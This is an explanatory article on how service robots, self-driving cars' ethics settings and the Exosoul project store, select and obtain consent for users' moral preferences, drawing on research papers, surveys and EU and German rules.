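# How robots represent their users' moral preferences: storage, selection and consent

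## What a robot needs to know about its user's moral preferences

Service robots guide passengers through airports, make deliveries in hospitals and, in a few places, tidy people's homes. Some researchers want these robots to act on their users' moral preferences as well as their instructions. A moral preference here is a view about how people should treat one another, for instance that someone who is ill should go ahead of someone who is merely in a hurry. To act on such a view, a robot needs a record of it in a form that software can compare and add up.

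*RobEthiChor* (Memon, Filippone and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of two airport passengers in wheelchairs, each with an assistive robot to take them to the gate. Alice is an athlete with an injured leg. Bob is elderly, and his flight boards shortly. They reach a lift that has room for one wheelchair and its robot. Airports handle wheelchair users every day, since between 1.2 and 2.4 per cent of passengers ask for special assistance and just over half of those need a wheelchair as far as the gate. No law settles whether Alice or Bob should go first, and reasonable people would disagree.

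### What the law settles and what it leaves open

Memon and colleagues distinguish hard ethics from soft ethics. Hard ethics consists of the laws and accepted rules of a setting, which the robot must follow whatever its user prefers. For example, it may not knock down a bystander to get Bob to his gate, even if Bob would not mind. Soft ethics consists of a person's own moral preferences within what those rules permit, and covers choices such as whether Alice waits for the next lift. In *A Self-Negotiation Framework for Ethical Decision-Making during Task Interruptions in Service Robots*, Reichert, Memon and colleagues (2026) have the robot act on its users' preferences unless doing so would break the law.

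The terms "hard ethics" and "soft ethics" come from the philosopher Luciano Floridi. In *Soft Ethics and the Governance of the Digital* (2018), he describes hard ethics as the moral reasoning that shapes or changes the law, and it can therefore oppose the law. His example is Rosa Parks, who refused to give up her bus seat to a white passenger although the law required it. Soft ethics covers the same moral ground but takes existing law as given and asks what one ought to do beyond it. For Floridi, neither is the law itself or a matter of personal taste. The distinction has shifted in robotics, where *Engineering Digital Systems for Humanity* (De Sanctis, Inverardi and Pelliccione, 2024) describes hard ethics as rules that legislation defines and soft ethics as personal preferences.

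A robot built on the adapted definition can never break an unjust law, as Rosa Parks did, because the law always takes precedence. Floridi thought it a mistake to rely on soft ethics where governments disregard human rights. More important for everyday use, a soft preference no longer has to be a good one. If Alice prefers never to give way to anybody, the robot will act on that preference because it is lawful, whereas under Floridi's soft ethics it would still matter whether she ought to give way.

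The rule "first come, first served" fits the scheme awkwardly. Both robot systems fall back on it when the users' preferences produce no agreement, and both papers connect it with hard ethics. But it does not bind users as a law does, because it is a default that they can override if their preferences agree.

### Profile, status and context

At the lift, Alice's robot uses three kinds of data. Her ethical profile is a structured record of what she values, usually with a separate part for each setting. Memon and colleagues build it from dispositions, which are tendencies to act in a certain way under certain conditions, and the user grades each one by how much it matters to her. Alice's user status lists the conditions that are currently true of her. The context is the facts about the situation that determine which part of the profile applies.

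| | What it records | Alice at the airport lift | Where it comes from |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ethical profile | What the user values | Give precedence to people in an emergency: 5; to injured people: 3; to elderly people: 2 | The user's answers, or inference from behaviour |
| User status | What is true of the user now | Injured: true; elderly: false | The user, sometimes a sensor or a document |
| Context | The facts of the situation | Airport; flight at 20:30; gate 11 | Sensors, boarding card, flight data |

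The profile and the status are easy to confuse because both describe the same person. Alice's injured leg is part of her status. Her profile gives injured people a 3, which expresses her view of how anyone with an injury should be treated, including strangers. Reichert and colleagues require a user's grade to apply to everyone alike, so nobody can reserve a high grade for themselves. A robot that assumed injured people want the injured to go first would get Alice wrong, because she ranks emergencies higher. When her robot negotiates with Bob's, Bob gets the lift.

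The distinction between status and context is less firm. Memon and colleagues treat status as part of context in the broad sense, but model it separately because it belongs to one person. Facts about the situation can also change a person's status. When the airline changes Bob's gate just before boarding, his robot picks up the change from the flight data and cites an emergency on his behalf, although his values have not changed. The three kinds of data also go out of date at different rates. A profile might stay valid for years, whereas "late for a flight" can become false in a minute if the plane is delayed.

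### Five tasks

Any such system has to obtain the user's preferences, store them, select those that apply, update them, and get the user's consent to all of this.

Researchers call the process of obtaining a user's preferences elicitation. Reichert and colleagues list three routes: the user states her preferences when she registers, the system starts with standard defaults and adapts them, or the system learns from her feedback. Memon and colleagues leave elicitation to others, but mention questionnaires, surveys, product reviews and social media activity as sources. These routes differ in how much the user gets to see. *Responsible Personalisation* (Andriella, Rezzani and colleagues, 2026) separates customisation, where the user sets the robot's behaviour explicitly, from personalisation, where the robot infers things about a particular person and keeps a model of them. The difference matters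 much more for a moral view than for the volume of a robot's voice, because a user can check a grade that she typed in herself but may never learn of one that software derived from her shopping.

Storing moral preferences as grades suits a machine because it can sum and compare them, but grades leave out the user's reasons, which often decide whether a preference carries over to a new case. The robot need not keep the profile itself. In Memon and colleagues' scenario, the passenger's phone app holds it for reuse at the next airport or hospital, and the robots destroy the passengers' information when the mission ends. Reichert and colleagues put each user's data in a software component that erases everything when it shuts down. When users compete for the robot's help, the data of a user who loses is erased as soon as the decision is made.

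The part of the profile that the robot selects is called the active profile, and selecting the right part depends on recognising the context. Alice gives injured people a 3 at the airport and a 4 in the hospital, and only her airport list includes people travelling with pets. A robot that mistakes the hospital for the airport will apply her real values in the wrong place.

Andriella and colleagues want robots to monitor how well their model of the user still fits, detect when recent behaviour contradicts it, and then revise the model or ask the user. This works well enough for a taste in music, but behaviour is poor evidence of moral preferences. A user who grades elderly people at 5 and then hurries past one may have changed her mind, or she may have fallen short of a standard she still holds. The robot can't tell which by watching her, so it has to ask.

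Consent has to cover more than a signature at the start. Reichert and colleagues let users withhold any detail of their status. Andriella and colleagues divide the life of a personalised robot into six phases: design, data collection, modelling, interaction, evaluation and end of life. The last phase includes respecting withdrawn consent and deleting or archiving both the raw data and the models learned from it, since a model trained on a user's answers can remain after the answers are deleted. Andriella and colleagues also say a robot should forget throughout its working life, not only when its owner disposes of it.

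### Three ways the record can be wrong

A record is stale if it was once right and no longer is. Alice may have graded injured people at 3 before she spent a week on crutches, and might grade them differently now. Andriella and colleagues warn that keeping data indefinitely entrenches old assumptions and can leave a robot serving a person who has since changed. Status goes stale faster than values but is easier to update, since a sensor or an airline can often supply the new fact.

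A record may lack something relevant because the user left it out on purpose or because nobody asked. In Reichert and colleagues' design, a condition that the user withholds does not count, and she may get worse service as a result. A person can grade only the dispositions on the list she is given, and the lists so far are short. Memon and colleagues used 12 dispositions in their tests, and Reichert and colleagues used 6. Designers may also be tempted to fill the gaps. Andriella and colleagues note that systems with little data on a new user tend to fall back on stereotypes. In a moral profile, that would mean assigning an elderly man the beliefs that elderly men are assumed to hold.

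A record is misrepresented if it was false from the beginning, because the user gave a false answer or the software drew a false conclusion. Reichert and colleagues guard against false claims about status. Their robot recognises only certain predefined emergencies, confirms some by scanning a boarding pass and infers others from its sensors; beyond that, they assume that users cooperate. No comparable check exists for values, since no document can verify a grade of 5. The rule that grades apply to everyone doesn't remove the temptation to cheat either. If an elderly user gives elderly people top marks for selfish reasons, the robot, judging by his profile, is less likely to find anyone else's claim stronger than his own.

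### Why not build in one ethic?

Earlier researchers gave robots a single set of principles chosen by the manufacturer, an attractive approach when so much can go wrong. Some programmed robots to simulate the results of each possible action and choose by a version of Isaac Asimov's fictional laws of robotics; others ranked a fixed list of rules. Memon and colleagues object that no universal ethic exists. De Sanctis and colleagues point to the Moral Machine experiments, which asked people around the world whom a driverless car should spare and found that answers varied with culture and demographic traits. Another argument is that if a machine decides on my behalf, its decisions should reflect my values and not those of an engineer I have never met. The Exosoul project, which Autili, De Sanctis and colleagues (2024) describe in a research roadmap also called *Engineering Digital Systems for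 Humanity*, takes this idea furthest. Its "software exoskeleton" stands between a person and the digital world and blocks or adapts interactions that the person would find morally wrong.

A sceptic might object that the robots could just ask, since Alice and Bob are both at the lift and could settle the matter in ten seconds. Memon and colleagues accept this and allow the robots to hand the decision back. Their argument for a stored profile rests on people who can't talk to each other or would rather not: those who share no language, those who are shy or don't want to discuss their health with a stranger, and those in separate vehicles. Such people exist, but they are a narrower group than the general case for personal profiles suggests.

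Memon and colleagues also predict that personal profiles will make people trust robots more. They tested their system on real robots, but with the profiles of ten invented characters, and Reichert and colleagues used ten fictional users in a simulation. Neither team has yet observed how an actual passenger feels about a robot that gave up her place based on her own grades. Personal profiles also don't remove the engineer's values from the robot. Reichert and colleagues concede that designers may unconsciously embed their own beliefs when they choose which dispositions to offer and which tasks activate them, and recommend that ethicists and groups of users take part in these choices.

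The most serious objection is that Alice's preferences also affect other people. De Sanctis and colleagues describe people in a "passive role", who enjoy or suffer the decisions of systems they do not operate. They have in mind applicants for loans and jobs, but a stranger at the lift is in the same position. Bob has a robot and a profile of his own, but a third traveller, on crutches, might have neither. The two robots would then settle the order without taking his injury into account, because Memon and colleagues' system handles two robots at a time and does not consider third parties. Reichert and colleagues' robot serves registered customers.

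People impose their moral preferences on strangers all the time, and without a robot Alice would have decided for herself whether to hold the door. This seems to justify a robot applying her preferences at a single lift. It is a less convincing defence of a stored profile, which applies the same grades at every lift she uses, often without her noticing that there was a choice, and leaves the man on crutches with nobody to appeal to. Hard ethics protects him from injury and unlawful treatment but, by definition, not from preferences that are lawful and unkind.

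### Robots on sale in 2026

All this is still research. A check of home and companion robots from three makers that were selling or taking orders in late 2026 found none that stores its owner's moral preferences. The sample is small, and another company may offer this function.

These robots store a different kind of information. The American company 1X opened orders in October 2025 for NEO, a humanoid for the home. *NEO Home Robot* (Jang, Sleeper and Børnich, 2025) advertises a memory that carries over from one conversation to the next, along with birthday reminders and grocery lists. According to The Robot Report, its privacy controls include zones that the robot will never enter and the blurring of people's faces. SMARTmania's Czech article *Žehlení, zalévání i úklid* adds that owners must admit any remote operator themselves and may decline to share data. 1X (2026) announced in April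 that its Californian factory had begun full-scale production, with first deliveries to customers planned for the same year. Global Times' *PrimeBOT’s 10,000th personal robot rolls off production line* reports that PrimeBOT started handing over personal robots to buyers in China on 1 October 2026 and had built 10,000 by early November, but it mentions no stored preferences. Buyers of a companion robot from Realbotix, due in the second half of 2027, choose among four characters, each with its own personality, voice and style of interaction.

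Research on personalised robots mostly covers users' routines and general traits rather than their moral preferences. *Reimagining Social Robots as Recommender Systems* (2026) gives the example of a robot that offers cereal when it sees its user pick up a bowl, which relies on a preference about routine. *RobotEQ 3.0* (2026) describes users along six dimensions: basic information, experience with robots, trust in robots, personality, autonomy and empathy. Empathy is related to morals, but a robot could not determine from an empathy score whether its user would let someone else go first.

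NEO's face blurring is perhaps the closest function on sale to a moral setting, since it protects visitors and not just the owner. The robot's conversational memory might also retain an owner's moral remark, but 1X describes no function that would turn such a remark into a rule about whom the robot should help first.

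## Ethics settings in self-driving cars

Before researchers proposed graded profiles for service robots, lawyers and philosophers debated a simpler record of a user's moral preferences, a single setting in a self-driving car. The owner would use it to choose in advance whom the car endangers when it cannot avoid hurting somebody. In Robohub's *An ethical dilemma* (2014), the philosopher Jason Millar imagines a car approaching a narrow tunnel on a mountain road when a child trips and falls in front of it. The car can hit the child or swerve into the wall and kill its passenger. A human driver would react in the moment, but the car follows instructions it was given earlier, and Millar asks who should give them.

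### The ethical knob

*The Ethical Knob* (Contissa, Lagioia and Sartor, 2017) proposes a control with three settings for the passenger to choose from. In altruistic mode, the car always sacrifices its own passengers to save people outside. In egoistic mode, it always sacrifices people outside to save its passengers. In impartial mode, it counts everyone equally and minimises the number of deaths, breaking ties with a default or a random choice. The passenger could change the setting from trip to trip, for instance when a child is on board.

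These three modes assume that it is certain who will die. It rarely would be, so Contissa and colleagues also describe a sliding scale. The user picks a number *x* between 0 and 1 as the weight of the passenger's life, and the life of a person outside gets the weight 1 − *x*. For each manoeuvre, the car multiplies the weight of the person it would endanger by that person's probability of dying, then chooses the manoeuvre with the lower result.

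Suppose swerving has a 50% chance of killing the passenger, and staying on course has a 90% chance of killing a pedestrian.

| Setting | Weight of passenger | Weight of pedestrian | Swerving | Staying on course | What the car does |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Altruistic | 0.2 | 0.8 | 0.2 × 0.5 = 0.10 | 0.8 × 0.9 = 0.72 | Swerves |
| Impartial | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25 | 0.5 × 0.9 = 0.45 | Swerves |
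| Egoistic | 0.8 | 0.2 | 0.8 × 0.5 = 0.40 | 0.2 × 0.9 = 0.18 | Stays on course |

In this crash the car stops swerving once *x* passes 0.9 / (0.5 + 0.9), or about 0.64. If a user values her own life one and a half times as much as a stranger's (*x* = 0.6), the car still swerves, as it would for an impartial user. If the pedestrian's risk is 0.7 instead of 0.9, the threshold drops to about 0.58 and her car stays on course. The car also multiplies each weighted risk by the number of people exposed to it. With four people in the car and two on the road, the original risks and *x* = 0.6 give 1.2 for swerving and 0.72 for staying, so the car stays on course. A user who has agreed to a value of *x* would therefore find it hard to say what she has agreed to in any particular crash.

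"Impartial" also leaves a moral question open. Contissa and colleagues consider a car that can stay on course, with a 0.9 chance of killing one pedestrian, or swerve, with a 0.6 chance of killing each of three bystanders. Minimising expected deaths means staying on course (0.9 against 1.8). Derek Leben has proposed an algorithm based on John Rawls's principle of favouring the worst off. A car that used it would swerve, because that lowers the highest risk to any individual from 0.9 to 0.6. Contissa and colleagues find this counterintuitive. Someone who did not know which of the four people she would be has a 22.5 per cent chance of dying if the car stays on course and 45 per cent if it swerves. Contissa and colleagues are probably right, but somebody has to choose between the two rules before the user sets the knob.

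A single number records much less about a user's moral preferences than the dozen graded dispositions in Memon and colleagues' airport system. It cannot represent a woman who would die to save a child but not to save another adult. It can also become outdated. A father who turns the knob to egoistic because his daughter is in the car may forget to turn it back and not notice, since the setting has no visible effect until there is a crash.

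### Legal responsibility

The knob appeals to Contissa and colleagues mainly for legal reasons. They argue that a human driver who did not cause the danger can escape punishment for staying on course and killing several pedestrians. If swerving would have killed a bystander, the driver can say that he let the pedestrians die but did not actively kill them. If swerving would have killed him, he can plead necessity, a defence for people who do harm to escape a present danger that they did not create.

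A programmer who writes the same choices into a car has a weaker claim to the necessity defence, because he is in no danger himself and decides deliberately and in advance. Contissa and colleagues doubt that any legal system would let him program a car to kill several pedestrians to save one passenger. The knob lets the person whose life is at stake decide, and they argue that the necessity defence then applies again. The user might still owe compensation, and an insurer would presumably charge more for an egoistic setting. If the passenger is not at risk, the setting has no effect and the car minimises deaths.

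A weak point in this argument is that necessity requires a present danger, and a user who turns the knob in her driveway faces none. Contissa and colleagues accept that a user who chooses in advance can no longer claim that she merely failed to act, but they still allow her the necessity defence. Germany's Ethics Commission on Automated and Connected Driving (2017), a panel of 14 experts appointed by the transport minister, was stricter. It said that a driver who kills one person to save others acts unlawfully, though he may not be culpable. Courts make that judgement afterwards, based on the circumstances, and the commission thought it would be hard to turn into a rule for programming cars.

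Contissa and colleagues also recognise that the scale needs a limit. A user who sets *x* at 0.99 values her life 99 times as much as a stranger's. Her car would take an action certain to kill a pedestrian to spare her a 2 per cent risk of death, and they question whether the legal defence of necessity could excuse that. They leave it to regulators and courts to decide how much egoism is lawful. If a knob allows an unlawful setting, they would hold the manufacturer liable as well as the user. They credit this point to the philosopher Patrick Lin, who opposes adjustable settings in his article *Here’s a Terrible Idea* (2014).

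If insurers charged egoists higher premiums, some people would choose the altruistic setting to save money, and the car would store their preference for cheaper insurance as if it were a moral preference.

### The case for one mandatory setting

Jan Gogoll and Julian Müller argued in 2017 that the law should give every car the same setting, one that minimises harm. They call this a mandatory ethics setting and contrast it with a personal ethics setting, which each owner chooses. They claim that personal settings would make everyone less safe, including the people who chose to protect themselves.

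Pan (2022) presents the model behind this in *Autonomous cars*, a set of slides on their paper. Three people travel in two cars, one alone and two together, and each person is equally likely to be in any seat. The cars then meet in a situation where the people in one of them must die. If both cars minimise deaths, only the lone traveller dies. If both protect their own passengers, the outcome depends on which car is in a position to choose. When that is equally likely to be either car, the expected number of deaths is 1.5.

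The table gives the chance that one of the three, a woman called Johanna, dies in such a crash. The figures for the two cases in which everyone makes the same choice come from Pan's totals, and those for the mixed cases follow from the same assumptions.

| | Others minimise deaths | Others protect themselves |
|---|---|---|
| **Johanna minimises deaths** | 1 in 3 | 2 in 3 |
| **Johanna protects herself** | 1 in 6 | 1 in 2 |

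If Johanna alone protects herself, she dies only when she is travelling alone (1 in 3) and the other car has the choice (1 in 2), so her risk is 1 in 6. Self-protection lowers her risk whatever the others do. The same is true for each of them, so they all choose it and all face a risk of 1 in 2, when they could have had 1 in 3. Game theorists call this a prisoner's dilemma, and a standard solution is a law that removes the choice.

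The arithmetic is correct, but it assumes that everyone is equally likely to occupy any seat, and in practice some people usually drive alone while others usually share. In this model, someone who always drives alone has an even chance of dying if everyone chooses the selfish setting and is certain to die under the mandatory one. For someone who always shares a car, the mandatory setting reduces the chance of dying from even to zero. It still saves lives overall, but it isn't in everyone's interest. The model also leaves out pedestrians, who have no setting to choose and can only be harmed by other people's. This seems only to strengthen the case for restricting selfish settings, though on grounds of fairness rather than mutual advantage.

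The argument also does not require a single setting. The dilemma arises because people are tempted to protect themselves by endangering others. A law that banned only settings above 0.5 would remove that temptation too. Some cars on altruistic settings would then sacrifice two passengers to save one stranger, which increases the number of deaths, but no owner has a selfish reason to choose such a setting.

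Gogoll and Müller's conclusion also depends on the empirical assumptions that people will buy the cars anyway and that most owners will be selfish if the law allows it.

### What people approve of and what they would buy

Bonnefon, Shariff and Rahwan ran six online surveys in 2015 with 1,928 participants in the United States. Their 2016 article, reprinted with notes in Science in the Classroom's *Driving on autopilot*, is the best-known evidence on the subject. In one survey, 76 per cent of participants thought it more moral for a car to sacrifice its one passenger than to kill ten pedestrians. When the sacrifice would save only one pedestrian, approval fell to 23 per cent.

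Participants in a further survey were reluctant to buy such a car. They imagined riding with a relative and rated how likely they were to buy a car that would sacrifice them both for the greater good. The median answer was 19 out of 100, against 50 for a car that protected its passengers. Another group divided 100 points among different algorithms. The self-sacrificing algorithm got a median of 50 points for morality and 50 for use in other people's cars, but only 33 for a car to buy themselves.

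Participants did not want the law to choose the setting either. Their median likelihood of buying a self-driving car was 59 if the government did not regulate the algorithm and 21 if it required the car to minimise casualties. Bonnefon and colleagues concluded that if a mandatory setting puts buyers off, and self-driving cars are much safer than human drivers, the delay in adoption could kill more people than the setting saves.

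These figures come from people recruited online for 25 cents each, who were asked about imaginary purchases at a time when very few of them could have ridden in a self-driving car. Bonnefon and colleagues warned that attitudes might change. The scenarios also made death certain, which may matter a good deal. Krügel and a co-author asked a representative sample in Germany about ordinary traffic situations in which the car's manoeuvre only shifted risk from one road user to another. Participants were willing to accept some risk themselves for the benefit of others, which suggests that the conflict is milder when the stakes are more realistic. If so, owners would be less selfish than Gogoll and Müller assume in their model, and a mandatory setting would be less necessary and less unpopular.

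Other later work mostly confirms that people approve of cars that save the most lives, which was never in much doubt. *Towards Developing Socially Compliant Automated Vehicles* (2025), a review, describes an online study by Joo and Kim (2023) in which participants rated algorithms that save the most lives as more ethical, and better for society, than ones that put passengers first.

The Moral Machine, a website that Awad and colleagues reported on in 2018, collected judgements on a far larger scale. *SimBench* (2025), a test of how well language models simulate human answers, puts the number of volunteers at 492,921. A typical question asks whether a car with failed brakes should kill a woman, a boy and a girl on a crossing, or swerve and kill its passengers, a woman and an elderly couple. The answers record what visitors thought a car should do, not how they would set their own car. Because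 the questions vary people's age and sex, a profile built from the answers would contain preferences that a car in Europe may not act on.

### Millar's argument and the people who never agreed

Millar thinks that designers should not answer the tunnel problem for the driver. He compares it to an end-of-life decision in medicine, where the patient decides whether to have chemotherapy or resuscitation, and a doctor who imposes an answer is being paternalistic. He argues that the tunnel problem has no correct answer of the kind an engineering problem can have, so technical skill gives designers no authority to decide it. A very old driver might always choose to die for the child, while most people might choose not to swerve, and Millar regards both choices as reasonable.

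He wants designers to seek users' explicit consent only when a decision is serious enough, as doctors do. His later *An Ethics Evaluation Tool for Automating Ethical Decision-Making* likewise argues that designers need the user's input in hard moral cases to respect autonomy and informed consent. The German commission shared part of his worry. It wrote that even if a programmer made the ethically right choice, someone other than the person whose life was at stake would still have made it, and a state that prescribed the choice would be acting very paternalistically.

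Millar's medical comparison supports letting drivers decide about their own lives, but not about the child's. A patient who refuses resuscitation decides about her own death, whereas a driver who chooses the egoistic setting decides that somebody else will die, and no rule of medical consent gives a patient that power. Millar's argument therefore supports altruistic settings much better than egoistic ones.

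An owner who chooses an altruistic setting puts her passengers at risk as well as herself. Contissa and colleagues write as if the person who sets the knob and the person at risk were the same, which is true of someone travelling alone. In a car with four people, one of them chooses for all four. A friend in the back seat may not know that the car will drive into a wall to save a stranger, and a small child cannot consent to it. The car could display its setting so that adults could decline the ride. That wouldn't work for pedestrians, who can't read the setting of every approaching car or stop crossing roads.

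The German commission offered a partial substitute for their consent. It reasoned that programming a car to minimise injuries could be justifiable if it lowered the risk to every road user equally. Since nobody knows before an accident who the victim will be, the commission argued, the programming was in the victim's interest too. It compared this to compulsory vaccination, which harms a few people but reduces the danger for everyone. An egoistic setting fails this test because it lowers the owner's risk by raising other people's. An impartial setting may not fully pass it either, because people who usually drive alone, like the driver in Gogoll and Müller's model, may benefit less than others.

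Some philosophers would avoid the problem by having no ethics settings. *No Ethics Settings for Autonomous Vehicles* argues that personal and mandatory settings both do serious moral damage because they program a car to choose one human life over another. Krügel's survey report gives a reason to doubt that removing the settings avoids the problem. Cars also distribute risk in normal traffic, and a simple rule such as braking hard still leaves the question of who should bear that risk. *Autonomous Vehicles and Ethical Settings* (2022) defends a hybrid of mandatory and personal settings as a compromise.

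### What the law allows

The German commission's ninth rule forbids a car to distinguish between potential victims by age, sex, or physical or mental condition. It also forbids offsetting victims against one another, and under it people who create the risks of traffic must not sacrifice those who are not involved. But the commission also refused to require drivers to give up their own lives. In its example, a car on a hillside road comes upon children playing and can avoid hitting them only by going over the cliff. The driver has no duty to die and the children, if they count as uninvolved, must not be sacrificed, so the rules give no clear answer. The commission admitted that it had not agreed on every case in which several lives are already in danger.

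Its report prepared the way for Germany's Autonomous Driving Act of 2021, although Kirchmair (2023), in *How to Regulate Moral Dilemmas Involving Self-Driving Cars*, refers to the act's "(non-)regulation" of moral dilemmas. The European Union's 2022 rules for approving fully automated vehicles are more direct. When a car cannot avoid endangering one life or another, it may not weigh people by personal characteristics or prioritize protecting people inside the vehicle over those outside.

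The second of these clauses rules out the egoistic position and, on the sliding scale, any setting above 0.5. In the terms used for service robots, this turns the question from one of soft ethics into one of hard ethics. The clause does not forbid a car to put strangers before its passengers, so it leaves room for an altruistic setting, though the same rules also require the car to minimise risks to its occupants. Neither clause mentions a choice by the owner.

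Both were still in force in 2026. The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/481* (2026) amended other parts of the rules in March, mainly to lift the limit of 1,500 registrations a year per vehicle type for cars that park themselves. These cars may drive no faster than 30 km/h while parking and must avoid every collision with people or obstacles in their path.

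## The Exosoul project: from questionnaire to stored profile

An ethics setting applies to only one car, so a driver who hires a different car has to set it again, and she can express only the preferences that the manufacturer provided controls for. Exosoul, a project at the University of L'Aquila in Italy, would give each person her own software to store her moral preferences and present them to any system she deals with, such as a car, a website or a care robot.

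### Software on the user's side

The project's summary uses an imaginary citizen called Aurora as its example. Her software exoskeleton might be a set of program libraries on her own computers, a wearable interface or, eventually, a chip in her body. For machines that act on their own, the project proposes an "ethical actuator". This component would sit between the machine's decision-making software and its moving parts and stop any action that Aurora's preferences rule out.

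Most of the decisions a digital assistant makes for its user would be small. In *Individual ethics and dispositions in the digital world* (2026), Donati, Gozzano and colleagues ask whether the assistant should turn off an ad blocker for an independent newspaper, lower the thermostat to save energy, or offer its user's earlier appointment to a man in a wheelchair. Hard ethics covers requirements that apply whoever the user is, such as a railway booking site's compliance with data protection law, while soft ethics covers choices that depend on the user, such as whether Aurora's assistant adds a carbon contribution to her ticket.

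*Exosoul* (Alfieri, Inverardi and colleagues, 2022) describes an early design in which a questionnaire gives each new user a default profile. When a website or an app raises a moral question, the software works out an answer from the profile and fills in the form or acts accordingly. The user confirms its choices, and her feedback gradually turns the default profile into a personal one. But one of the project's reasons for building the software is that people face more moral decisions online than they can attend to, and a user who has to confirm every choice saves little effort. Once she stops checking, the profile has to be accurate, because she is no longer there to catch its mistakes.

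The project also expects the exoskeleton to settle questions of liability, because responsibility would pass from the makers of autonomous systems to users, according to the ethics they specified. Contissa and colleagues made a similar case for the ethical knob. This argument is reasonable when the user specified the preference herself, but if the software inferred it from a personality test or from her answer to a different question, she would be responsible for a decision she never made.

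### Places to keep a profile

Donati and colleagues want the profile to be stored in software that the user owns, or with a third party she chooses and trusts. It could also be stored on the service provider's servers or in the robot, as it is for registered users of Reichert and colleagues' service robot. The table shows what each location lets the user do, leaving aside any legal rights she may have.

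| Where the profile sits | Inspect it | Move it | Delete it |
|---|---|---|---|
| The user's own software | All of it, if the software shows it in readable form | To any system that accepts its format | The original, but not copies or conclusions that other systems have kept |
| A third party she trusts | What the third party shows her | If the third party lets her export it | On the third party's word, or an auditor's |
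| The robot | What the robot's screen or app shows her | Usually not, so she enters it again for the next robot | When the robot erases it, for instance at shutdown |
| The provider's servers | What the provider shows her | If the provider lets her export it | On the provider's word, including for backups |

The user's own software gives her the most control, though less than the project's language of shields and empowerment implies. The exoskeleton has to reveal something about her to be useful. Each time Aurora's assistant offers her appointment to a stranger, the booking system receives a little information about her values, and after enough bookings its operator could build its own profile of her. Exosoul's remedy is "active data", which carries its own rules for use and sharing and can destroy itself when someone breaks them. The project accepts that the receiving system would have to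 cooperate, and plans to set requirements for the makers of such systems and have users deal only with those who comply. But some users will have no alternative, for example if their town has only one hospital.

Moving a profile also requires a common format, and none exists. Even the Exosoul model and the airport system of Memon and colleagues, which share a co-author, Paola Inverardi, use different formats. The airport robots read grades such as "elderly people: 2", whereas the Exosoul model stores groups of four scores that describe actions, so neither could use the other's profile without a translation. The grades are also easier to inspect, since a user can see at once whether she agrees with a 2 for elderly people but would need help to make sense of (1, 4, 1, 3).

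Several of the same researchers have since worked on software that would connect users' profiles to machines. In *A Reference Architecture for Ethical Aware Autonomous Systems* (2026), Autili, De Sanctis and colleagues start from a standard control loop, in which a system monitors its surroundings, analyses what it finds, plans a response and carries it out, using a shared store of knowledge. They add ethical checks to every stage, along with an "Ethic Connector" that manages users' profiles, negotiates with other systems and explains decisions. They checked their requirements with experts and applied the design to scenarios involving body sensors in healthcare and assistive robots. A connector like this could run on the user's phone or inside the robot, and its location largely determines how much control she has over her profile. Boltz, Getir Yaman and colleagues (2024) propose a related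 design that adds audits by a third party. Their example is a robot that helps to sort patients in an emergency department. Audits would be most useful when profiles are stored on a company's servers (the bottom row of the table), because a user cannot check for herself that her profile has been deleted.

### Sorting people into types

The project first tried to obtain a profile using personality tests. Alfieri and colleagues recruited 330 people at the University of L'Aquila, removed 13 with extreme scores and analysed the other 317, whose average age was 20.5. Participants spent about 15 minutes rating statements from seven psychological scales. Two measured ethical outlook, in the form of idealism (a belief in firm principles and in avoiding harm) and relativism (a belief that right and wrong depend on the situation). The others measured honesty-humility, conscientiousness, Machiavellianism,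 narcissism and normativism (the view that values come from external norms such as law and order). Participants also reported how often they violated other people's privacy, infringed copyright and took precautions online.

A statistical program then grouped people with similar scores. The data suggested two clusters, which the researchers named "virtuous" and "opportunist". They also tried four clusters, to match a theory that classifies people by whether they are high or low in idealism and in relativism.

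| | Two clusters | Four clusters |
|---|---|---|
| People in each | Virtuous 210, opportunist 107 | Legalist 86, sensible 79, opportunist 77, virtuous 75 |
| Silhouette value | 0.3 | 0.2 |
| Variation explained in privacy violations | 7.6% | 7.4% |
| Variation explained in copyright infringement | 8.7% | 8.3% |
| Variation explained in caution online | 2.0% | 3.5% |

The silhouette value measures how much closer people are to their own cluster than to the nearest other cluster. It ranges from −1 to 1, and values near zero mean that the clusters overlap. Alfieri and colleagues considered both values acceptable. The percentages, which follow from their test statistics, are the share of the differences between participants that cluster membership accounts for.

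Opportunists reported worse behaviour on average. If one person were picked at random from each of the two clusters, the opportunist would report more privacy violations about two times in three, compared with one in two by chance. The groups do differ, but the difference is a poor basis for acting on behalf of an individual. Four clusters did no better than two, except slightly on caution, and the legalist, sensible and virtuous groups didn't differ in privacy violations.

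The paper reports 98.7 per cent correct classification, which means that a formula put that share of participants back into the right cluster using the same scores that had defined the clusters. The figure does not measure how well a cluster predicts behaviour. Participants reported their own behaviour in the same sitting as they completed the personality scales, and nobody checked what they went on to do.

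Another problem is that the law covers much of this behaviour. One item, for example, asked about using software without a licence. Even if a profile correctly records that its owner does this, the exoskeleton cannot act on it, because hard ethics forbids it to help her. The study therefore tested the profiles largely on conduct they were not meant to guide.

### Thirteen everyday situations

A year later the project changed its method. In *Ethical Preferences in the Digital World* (2023), Alfieri, Donati and colleagues cited the "poor predictive powers" of the first questionnaire. They could not predict what a person would do in a particular case from knowing that she was idealistic or Machiavellian. They had also come to think that using such labels amounted to judging the people the software was meant to serve.

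Their new questionnaire describes thirteen situations and asks whether the user would take a certain action in each. In one, a ticket machine at the post office breaks down as she is leaving, a clerk starts writing numbers by hand for a messy line of customers, and she is asked whether she would stop and help. In another, she finds a wallet with €1,000 and no identification and is asked whether she would hand it in. Other scenarios involve donating to Wikipedia, changing her own exam grades online, and a roommate who showers every day during water rationing. After each answer, the user scores how much four considerations affected her choice, from 1 (very little) to 5 (very much): the consequences for others, the consequences for herself, her personal experience, and respect for the law. She gives these scores to explain a single choice, unlike the grades in Memon and colleagues' system.

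In a first trial in Italian, 122 people took part and 88 finished, taking 26 minutes on average. In one scenario, a private park has trees with ripe fruit, the gate is open and nobody is around. Of the 88 participants, 76 (86 per cent) said they would not go in and steal some fruit. Alfieri and colleagues had written this scenario to bring out respect for the law, which received the highest average score among those who refused (4.04), closely followed by personal experience (4.01).

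Alfieri and colleagues had a similar difficulty with a scenario about a lie that damages an acquaintance's good name. Fourteen people said they would not tell her. The researchers explain this mainly by the participants' concern for the consequences to themselves, which averaged 4.36, but personal experience averaged higher, at 4.43. Experience scored above 4 in nearly every result they published, including 4.70 among the ten people who would donate to Wikipedia. They conclude that this score, one of four in every answer, isn't very informative, and they plan to split it into one score for the gratification a choice brings and another for the social image it creates.

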